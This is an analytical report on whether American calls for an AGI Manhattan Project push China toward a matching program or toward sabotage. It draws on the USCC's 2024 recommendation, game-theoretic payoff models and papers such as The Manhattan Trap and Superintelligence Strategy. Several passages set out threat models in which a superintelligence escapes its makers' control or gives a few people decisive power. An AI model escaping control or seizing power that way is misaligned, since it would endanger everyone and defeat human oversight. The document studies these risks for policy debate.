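# Whether calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the US–China race

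## What has been called for, and what is in dispute

An "AGI Manhattan Project" is a proposed American program, led and funded by the state, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible and before China does. AGI means AI that is as good as or better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The proposal reached Congress on 19 November 2024 as the first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's (USCC) *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security.

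Critics argue that calls for an AGI Manhattan Project lead China to believe the United States is seeking dominance, and so encourage it to start its own crash program or sabotage the American one. Others reply that the two countries are racing regardless of what anyone in Washington recommends. Knowing what Americans have proposed, announced, and funded helps in judging between these views.

### The recommendation of November 2024

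USCC asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI, and recommended two specific actions. First, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress mostly votes money a year at a time, which makes it hard for companies to decide whether to build things that take years to pay off. Second, Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX" rating.

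The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A supplier must fill DX orders before ordinary military orders, which carry a lower rating, and before private orders. Applied to AI, this would presumably mean that the project got chips, servers and power equipment before everyone else, including much of the armed forces.

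Beyond that, the plan includes no budget, deadline or lead agency. In a same-day Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong noted that the commission had offered no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave a little more detail in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The commission therefore seems to have had in mind something closer to a very large purchasing program than to the secret government laboratory that the name suggests.

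Kuiken's reasons bear on how a Chinese reader would interpret the proposal. He told Axios that everyone seemed to be headed toward AGI and that the United States had to be "the first mover". He had urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. This argument from precaution does not depend on a finding that China was ahead, or even that it had a crash program, so a reassuring intelligence report could do little to weaken it. Asked about the danger of people losing control of such a system, he granted that there were risks along the way but said he would still rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

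The commission's definition of AGI is also broader than the usual one. USCC described systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, which is the usual meaning, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A foreign government would care about the difference. A machine that matches a competent engineer is an enormous economic asset, but one that outperforms every weapons designer, codebreaker and strategist might give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. The recommendation does not claim that AGI would provide such an advantage, but a worried reader could infer it from the wording.

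All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. But they were voting on the whole document, whose 32 recommendations covered matters as far apart as biotechnology and duty-free parcels, so the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for an AGI race than it may seem. The commissioners also picked the ten recommendations they considered most important, and listed the call for an AGI Manhattan Project first.

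The commission's recommendations are not binding. It can study, hold hearings and advise, but it has no power to spend money or direct an agency. A law firm's note for importers, *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, described the commission as generally hardline and said its proposals often lead to no action. Kuiken considers it more influential. In a ChinaTalk podcast interview, *The China Commission's Report*, he said the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology firms, came from the commission. He also said the idea of screening American investment in China came from the commission or from members of Congress. On this record, a recommendation is an early but rather unreliable sign of what Congress might do.

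### The original project

The Manhattan Project was the secret program, run by the US Army with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. It began in 1942, out of fear that Germany would get a bomb first. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and most didn't know what the plants were for. The scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

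People have compared AI to many things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that the nuclear comparison appears to have become dominant and is everywhere in government rhetoric and policy debate. The comparison has a flaw for the present question, because nobody publicly called for the original project. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a private letter, most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and the government kept the secret from the public until Hiroshima, though not from Soviet spies. The public calls for an AGI project came before any such program, and there may never be one.

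### Calls, announcements and programs

Because of that reversal, this report distinguishes between calls, announced programs and running programs. A call is a public recommendation or demand for a crash program. An announced program is one that a government has said it will carry out. A running program has staff and contracts and is spending money. A rival can learn from a call that some Americans want a crash program, but it can observe a running program directly, for example by counting the buildings. The stages need not come in sequence, since the original Manhattan Project ran for years without being announced.

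The recent American calls began a few months before the commission's report. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that the democracies had to win. The essays were partly a forecast and partly a call. Aschenbrenner held no office, and no public money or legal authority backed what he wrote. The commission's recommendation in November was an outright, official call, but it was backed only by the commission's standing as an advisory body.

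In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of one of the original project's sites. A cabinet secretary whose department owns the national laboratories carries more weight than a commissioner. But Wright was describing a race he thought was already under way, and he attached no bill, budget or order to the comparison, so his remark hardly counts as a call.

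In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, on which AI models would speed up research. Trump had the legal authority to direct the department, but a president cannot appropriate money, so it had to work with what Congress had already granted. Within weeks the department had signed agreements with two dozen organizations, including leading AI companies, so the program was running fairly soon after it was announced. But Genesis aims to use AI in science, and Trump did not task the department with reaching AGI before China. It resembles the commission's proposal mainly in the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

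The Super Intelligence Force, which dates from October 2026, has the most alarming name of the series but the least substance. Trump announced that four officials would lead it: the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. No statute gives the Force any powers, and it has no money of its own, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, and it is not a program to build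 anything. Ferguson has meanwhile opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the firms that any American crash program would most need.

Stan reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the phrase therefore now covers AI of every kind, including software that sorts mail. A reader abroad who missed that order could easily think from the Force's name that it is meant to build superintelligence in the technical sense.

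All of this falls well short of what the commission asked for, which was multiyear funding for the leading companies and first claim on the supply chain, in pursuit of AGI. Wright offered a slogan, Genesis is a science program that runs on existing funds, and the Force is a committee.

### What became of the recommendation

The commission did not publicly repeat its proposal the following year. The 28 items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) include no public recommendation for an AGI crash program. The list's AI recommendations are narrower. The commission wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them, and it wanted a task force on robots and other autonomous systems.

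The text of the eighth recommendation refers the reader to a classified annex on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". It is second among that year's key recommendations in the USCC's online list, *Recommendations*. When ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider jokingly asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken told him to look at the classified annex, then remarked that the AGI project had been the commission's number one recommendation the year before. His remark doesn't establish that the annex concerns AGI, because the item belongs to a chapter whose public recommendations also deal with biotechnology, chip exports, quantum computing and drone factories, and it could concern any of them. It is not known whether the commission repeated the AGI proposal in secret, altered it or dropped it.

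The reasoning behind the 2024 proposal survived in public, but it was applied to quantum computing. USCC urged a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant funding. It justified the goal by presuming that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. This is the same precautionary argument that Kuiken made. The passage also comes closer to the language of decisive advantage than anything in the AGI recommendation. The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum computing "(and artificial intelligence)" will "gain asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". That falls short of defeating a nuclear deterrent, but it would probably still worry a military planner in Beijing.

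In 2026 the commission's interest moved toward data, chips and the spread of AI through industry. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, restated the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument was that China's factories generate data for training AI and that American controls on computing power may do little to stop China from turning that data into an advantage. By August, Kuiken had changed his answer about what mattered most. He called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

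USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarized the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. They include an "American data initiative" and security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in sensitive American uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that their sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no crash program, but it covers only some of the recommendations, so it does not show whether the full report calls for one.

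Public evidence suggests that the commission made its AGI proposal only once, though it has not disowned the idea. Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, told ChinaTalk that it had been "way ahead of the curve". Schneider instead said that the proposal had lost its urgency because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job without the government.

### What is in dispute

The fear that calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the race is a version of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond, even if neither wants a conflict. The standard examples involve military hardware, such as battleships or missile defenses. An advisory commission's recommendation only proposes a step that others might take, and it is not obvious that a proposal is enough to prompt a response.

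One dispute is whether calls for a program affect China at all, or whether only a program would. A real crash program could alarm Beijing even if the 2024 recommendation changed nothing there. The American record provides some evidence, since it contains two years of calls and comparisons but no publicly known crash program. If China reacted to anything of this sort in those years, it reacted to words or to a program it suspected. But if Beijing did not react to the calls, that would be little evidence of how it would respond once a program was funded.

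People also confuse causing a race with speeding one up. Evidence that China was pursuing AGI before November 2024 would be a good answer to the claim that the commission started the race, but not to the weaker claim that the calls made an existing race faster or a slowdown harder to negotiate. That claim is harder to test, because it requires some idea of what China would have done anyway. Within two weeks of the commission's report, the US government tightened its controls on chip exports to China, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled Washington and no doubt encouraged Beijing. A Chinese decision from the spring of 2025 could therefore owe something to the report, the export controls, DeepSeek's model or the rapid progress of American companies.

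It is also unclear how China would respond. It might start or enlarge a crash program of its own to match the American one. It might try preventive sabotage, covert or open, to disable the American project before it succeeds. Or it might ignore the calls, spend its money on putting AI to work in factories, or seek an agreement. A matching program would speed up the race, while successful sabotage would slow it and make it much more likely to end in war, though writers on the subject often mention the two together as if they were degrees of the same reaction.

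They also depend on different beliefs in Beijing. China's government would have reason enough to compete if it expected the United States to get richer and better armed. It would probably attack American laboratories or data centers, and risk retaliation, only if it believed that the project could work, that it would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and that little time was left to stop it.

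## The case that calls push China toward a matching program

Chinese leaders would need to be convinced of much less to order a matching program than to attack American data centers. They would only have to think that the Americans would probably build AGI whatever China did, and that China would regret having held back. Critics of the calls argue that American officials are persuading Chinese leaders of both.

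### From a call to a Chinese program

The argument begins with American officials saying that they will race to AGI and that their aim is dominance. Chinese leaders, who had been unsure how far the US would go, now think it more likely that the US will build AGI even if China doesn't. Restraint then looks unsafe to them, so they commit more money, chips and people to China's own effort. American officials cite the increase as proof that China was racing all along, and call for a bigger American effort. If each step happens, two governments that would both rather not race can end up racing, each with real evidence that the other started it.

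The worry predates the commission's report. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were concerned that talk of a race, even without an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come closest to arguing that calls for an American project push China toward a matching one. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story of a race takes hold. They cite the commission's recommendation as one sign that it has done so in Washington.

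A Chinese analyst would not need to exaggerate American talk of winning, which is easy to document. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated pursuit of "global AI dominance". President Biden's senior officials were also blunt in private about wanting to keep China from getting there first, according to Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials believe AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyberattack, and adds that the first country to get it might find a way to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal.

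It is harder to show that the calls changed Beijing's estimate. Chinese leaders can also watch what Washington does, and some of its actions suggest that it is not set on winning a race. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Beijing may also have assumed for years that the Americans would build whatever they could, in which case it would learn little from a call. And it may dismiss a commission's recommendation because the commission gives up nothing by making it.

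Washington treated DeepSeek's progress as proof of a race with China. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that within days of DeepSeek releasing its model in late January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The episode shows that Washington reacts strongly to Chinese success, but not that an American call produced that success. The release came only about two months after the commission's report, which is almost certainly too soon for the report to have prompted it.

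### Whether the race was there to begin with

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique of the commission's evidence on the day its report came out. He pointed out that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended racing to build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely asked why the commission had left out the evidence for this claim, if it had solid evidence. He also noted that far more people would read the short news story, which carried Helberg's remark unchallenged, than the report.

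Lovely found technical mistakes as well. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. He also thought their definition of AGI was too muddled to serve as a goal. These mistakes are embarrassing in a proposal for a wartime effort, but they have little bearing on China, and AGI could still matter as much as the commissioners thought.

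Lovely's own evidence about Chinese intentions was fairly weak. Part of it was a 2017 government plan whose targets looked like ordinary industrial growth, and a public document of that age reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted by late 2024. His best argument was that a hawkish commission with every reason to prove that China had a crash program did not do so. This is some evidence against such a program, though perhaps weaker than he thought. Kuiken, who proposed the recommendation, had urged his colleagues not to wait for proof, and the commission can keep sensitive material in a classified annex, as it did the following year.

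Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and were used to justify a large buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison fits the chain well because the United States built more missiles in response to a gap that did not exist. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, has since used the comparison against a different claim, that China will win if the United States slows its AI development. Vagle thinks this claim rests on a misreading of China's capabilities.

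Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper, went further in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage with the same argument in more detail: a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. On this view, the fiction is dangerous because Chinese leaders may come to believe it and act on it, which would make it true.

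Many of the people who tell the story of a US–China AI race also stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story through newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation by saying that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance. The article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it should not count as independent support for his research. An interested party can also be right, since a company that wants subsidies and light regulation would make the same speeches if the race were real.

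These critics' history is in some tension with their forecast. If Americans had been promoting a race since at least 2018, and China still did not appear to be racing to superintelligence in October 2026, then a great deal of American talk had not produced the response the critics fear. They have some reasonable answers. The talk became louder and more official from 2024, a Chinese program could be secret, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not race for it until something changes their minds. But these answers turn the argument into a prediction about what calls may do in the future, and Chinese policy so far offers little support for it.

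Another criticism concerns the use of the Manhattan Project as a model. Gibbons says writers have neglected three parts of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control. She thinks a closer look at them shows the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash program would leave it with less of both. She also cites two other experts who observe that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful tool that its users can improve.

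The think tank CNAS (2025) objects that comparisons to the Manhattan Project, an arms race or a moonshot point policy at the wrong goal. In its view, AI has no clear endpoint, and the country that builds the most advanced models first will not necessarily gain the lasting military and economic advantage. If that is right, the name "Manhattan Project" could do some harm by itself, by encouraging leaders in Beijing to think of AI as a bomb. A leader who thinks of AI that way cannot accept being a year behind, as they could if they saw it as a technology to spread through factories and hospitals.

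### The Manhattan Trap

The argument depends on restraint becoming unsafe for China once the United States seems likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) offers a theory of when that would happen. Katzke and Futerman wrote it within weeks of the commission's report and did not study Chinese reactions to the report. They accept, for the sake of argument, the premises of people who want a race, and work out what follows. They focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because they think a country might get most of the benefit of AGI by spreading it through the economy, even if it wasn't the first to build it.

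Katzke and Futerman begin by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability would have to be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or have time to interfere. The two also assume that states are rational, care above all about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do, since a government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race. They take these assumptions, without defending them, from advocates of an American lead such as Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority".

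Katzke and Futerman then argue that a race would risk war. If whoever finishes first can overcome everyone else, each state must see the other's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project succeeds. A rival could also steal the work, including a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it run), and so close the gap with little effort. An American crash program might therefore end up supplying a Chinese one, much as secrets from the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for Washington, since China keeps pace if its spies can get in and has more reason to use force if they can't.

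They concede that China might leave an American project alone if it thought its own chance of winning was good enough. Having that chance would mean having a matching program, which would undermine one of the main arguments for racing. Advocates often hope that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down near the end and make its systems safe, but it would not have that lead in a race close enough to reassure China.

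Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of it is greater, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy its makers if it escaped their control. The rapid leap needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to adapt methods of control, and competitors would be shifting resources from safety to capability. They add that even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army.

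A rational state might still build superintelligence, as a numerical example in the paper shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers this just as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds.

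The same arithmetic applies to China. If it expected only a 5% chance that the United States would build superintelligence, it would hold back. A call that raised its estimate to 20% would lead it to start building, even if its ambitions and its worry about losing control stayed the same.

### The trust dilemma in numbers

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing make the US–China race a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, explains that people who consider the race inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable,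 meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so a call alone could push China to race by leading it to expect that the US will.

The payoff table that Katzke and Futerman print does not fit their description. In it, mutual restraint pays each side 10 and mutual racing pays each side 1. If only one side races, the racer gets 0 and the side that held back gets 2. On those numbers restraint is the better choice in every case, so there is no dilemma at all, while their text states that a player should defect if the other one does. The likeliest explanation is that they transposed two entries. With those swapped, a state's payoffs are:

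| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. The state's expected payoff is 10p if it also holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above 1/9. With these payoffs, a government would hold back even if it thought the odds were nearly eight to one that its rival would race.

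Because that threshold is so low, Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect inspection. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an adaptation of their paper in AI Frontiers, argues that states will tolerate more doubt about each other the worse they think a race would be. They also expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to monitor, since it would need enormous data centers and would not yet be part of the civilian economy. This expectation is more doubtful, because if AI has no clear endpoint, as CNAS holds, inspectors might struggle to distinguish a superintelligence project from a large commercial one.

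The low threshold depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2, so that a state gains almost nothing by winning. If racing alone is worth 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff from racing is 9p + (1 − p), or 1 + 8p, and the state restrains itself only if p is above 1/2. If racing alone is worth 12, the expected payoff from racing is 1 + 11p. This is more than the 10p from restraint for every possible p, so the state races even if it knows its rival is holding back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the state's beliefs about its rival no longer affect its choice.

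Suppose an American call lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability of American restraint from 0.6 to 0.4. The brackets give the expected payoff from restraint, then from racing.

| Payoff for racing alone | Restrains if p is above | Choice at p = 0.6 | Choice at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 | Restrain (6 against 1.6) | Restrain (4 against 1.4) |
| 9 | 1/2 | Restrain (6 against 5.8) | Race (4 against 4.2) |
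| 12 | No value of p | Race (6 against 7.6) | Race (4 against 5.4) |

The call changes China's choice only when racing alone is worth 9. If racing alone is worth 2, China has too much to lose from a race for a modest loss of confidence to change its decision, and if it is worth 12, China would race even without the call.

This call matters only within quite a narrow range of payoffs. With the other payoffs fixed, a fall in Beijing's estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 changes its choice only if racing alone is worth between 8.5 and about 9.3. A running American program might lower the estimate much further, say from 0.9 to 0.1, which would change the choice if racing alone were worth anything from 1 to nearly 9.9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how Chinese leaders would rank the outcomes, but the general point should hold for other numbers too. A small change in belief changes a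 government's choice only if it was already close to undecided, so the critics' argument against the calls works only if Beijing was.

Fear of being left behind can also put it there. In the table, restraining alone has a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 each side gets from mutual racing. If a decisive advantage would put the loser at the winner's mercy, 0 may be far too high. If the payoff for restraining alone is −10 instead, and the payoff for racing alone is again 2, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 11/19, or about 0.58. The same call would then push China into a race even though it had almost nothing to gain by winning.

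Katzke and Futerman could reply that mutual racing might end in war or loss of control, so its payoff should fall too. If it falls to −9, the threshold returns to 1/9. Much therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders think losing a race would be far worse than running one.

### How much leaders want to win

One objection to the trust dilemma is that leaders may value victory more than Katzke and Futerman assume. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but fear even more that the other will get it first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organization RAND, use the rival label in their title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and their model includes the returns that investment brings along the way. Those returns are a problem for any argument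 that treats racing as mostly a disadvantage, because companies and armies can use better AI long before anyone reaches superintelligence.

But fear and ambition have different effects in these games. A government that races only out of fear would stop if it were sure its rival had stopped. It is in a trust dilemma with a high threshold, where calls are likely to do the most damage. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it would race even against a rival it knew was holding back. The Lowy Institute uses its "suicide region" to argue that the race can't be stopped, but governments in that region race out of fear, so the idea gives some support to critics of the calls.

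Katzke and Futerman have two replies to the objection about victory. They point out that advocates of a race justify it as self-defense, to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, not as a bid for hegemony. They also say their analysis works even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint to winning.

The reply is correct that a mild preference for mutual restraint still makes the game a trust dilemma, as when mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone 9.9. But the threshold for holding back is then about 0.91, so each government must be nearly certain that the other will hold back too. The paper's confidence in imperfect inspection therefore depends on a strong preference for mutual restraint, which it bases on the extreme dangers of a race. Leaders who doubt those dangers would want much better inspection than the paper describes.

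The self-defense reply fits badly with how Americans have talked. The commission asked for a race, and the administration wants dominance. Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies would permanently keep the sort of lead they had when the Soviet Union fell. They may sincerely think of all this as defense, but a Chinese reader has no particular reason to agree, especially about 1991, which the Chinese Communist Party remembers as the year a ruling communist party lost its state.

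This suggests a stronger version of the critics' argument. So far a call has only slightly lowered Beijing's estimate of American restraint. If Chinese leaders instead concluded that racing alone was worth 12 to Washington, they would expect the Americans to race no matter what. Their estimate of American restraint would fall close to zero, and they would race even if their own threshold was only 1/9. Both governments would then race even though only one had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. But Beijing would need strong evidence to conclude this, and an advisory commission's recommendation is weak evidence of what a president wants.

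*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each kind of game would arise. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both sides by an amount C.

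By their formulas, when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, a race is the only stable outcome if C is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If C is above about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

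Calls can also change the game by changing what Beijing thinks is at stake. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable once C passes about 0.8. Suppose Chinese leaders put C at 1.2 and believe that second place would be tolerable. They then have reason to pause as long as the Americans do. If American talk of dominance convinces them that second place means subjugation, racing becomes the only stable outcome, even with C still at 1.2. This damage would be harder to repair than a loss of trust, because Beijing would still want to race even if inspectors assured it that the Americans had paused.

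The model gives less reason to think that American restraint would prevent a race. Suppose the leading state would win four times out of five if both paused. A mutual pause is then stable only if C is above about 3.1, because the trailing state has the most to gain from a sprint. If China is behind, as Trump insists, Beijing would have to fear losing control considerably more than it would in an even contest for a pause to hold. At a C of 2, for example, China would race whether or not anyone in Washington had called for a crash program.

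Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is growing, which would make a pause easier to sustain. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and government initiatives led by Britain and the United States, so it shows little about how Beijing sees the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

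All these models treat each country as a single decision maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party trying to keep the presidency may make choices that harm the country in the long run. A politician might call for a crash program to win votes, and a company might do so to win contracts, without either caring much how Beijing will react.

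## The case that a crash program invites sabotage

China could also respond to an American crash program by trying to stop it. Katzke and Futerman count this among the dangers of a race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a whole policy around it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, when the paper came out in March 2025. They want the United States to compete hard, with more chip factories at home, more military drones and strict control over who gets advanced chips. But they oppose an American attempt to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else, because they expect rivals to wreck the attempt.

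### The objection to the commission's plan

Hendrycks and colleagues call the commission's proposal a "monopoly" strategy. As they describe it, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Top researchers would build superintelligence there to gain a "strategic monopoly", essentially a decisive military advantage.

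They think the government could neither hide nor protect such a place. Satellites would find it, and an enemy could attack it before it had produced anything. In a Lawfare interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks added that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. Many of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, so the project would depend on people whose families Beijing could pressure.

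Their other objection is that rivals lose whether or not the project is well run. If the Americans keep control of a superintelligence, they can use it against China. If they lose control of it, China is in danger along with everyone else. American work on safety would therefore only partly reassure Beijing. Suppose Chinese leaders rate subjugation as a harm of 10 and human extinction as 100, and expect one or the other if the project succeeds. Raising the chance of American control from 90% to 99% lowers their expected harm from 19 to 10.9, but even perfect control would leave it at 10. Washington could lower it further only by changing what it planned to do with the system. Hendrycks told Frazier, his interviewer, that rivals might tolerate a project under "more agreeable conditions", such as clear sharing of the benefits.

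This description of the proposal goes well beyond what the commission wrote. The reference to the Defense Production Act is fair, since the DX rating rests on that law, and the commission's odd definition of AGI gives some grounds for mentioning superintelligence. But the commission asked for contracts with AI companies, not a desert compound, and it did not mention a monopoly. Work under those contracts might be spread across commercial data centers already visible to satellites, so the objection about a conspicuous compound mostly doesn't apply to its proposal.

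The objection that a crash program would threaten rivals is stronger, and the misreading lends it some support. If three well-connected Americans read the recommendation as a bid to rule the world, a Chinese analyst could easily read it the same way.

### The decision tree

Hendrycks and colleagues use a decision tree to show where an American superintelligence project could lead. The outcome depends on whether China disables the project, which country gets ahead, whether the leader keeps control of its AI, and whether that AI produces superintelligence or some other decisive weapon.

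The question about control concerns what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and so build better AI systems. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company that goes from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The main paths are:

| What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|
| China disables the American project | Escalation |
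| China gets ahead and controls a decisive weapon | American defeat |
| The leading country loses control of the recursion | Human extinction |
| The US gets ahead and keeps control, but gets no decisive weapon | Escalation |
| The US gets ahead, keeps control and gets a decisive weapon | American monopoly |

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

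The authors call extreme escalation the typical outcome, but they do not estimate how likely each branch is. Their argument that the project would probably fail does not need precise estimates. If the United States had an 80% chance of a favorable outcome at each of the four steps, it would reach the monopoly only about 41% of the time. It would need about 84% at each step to have even odds.

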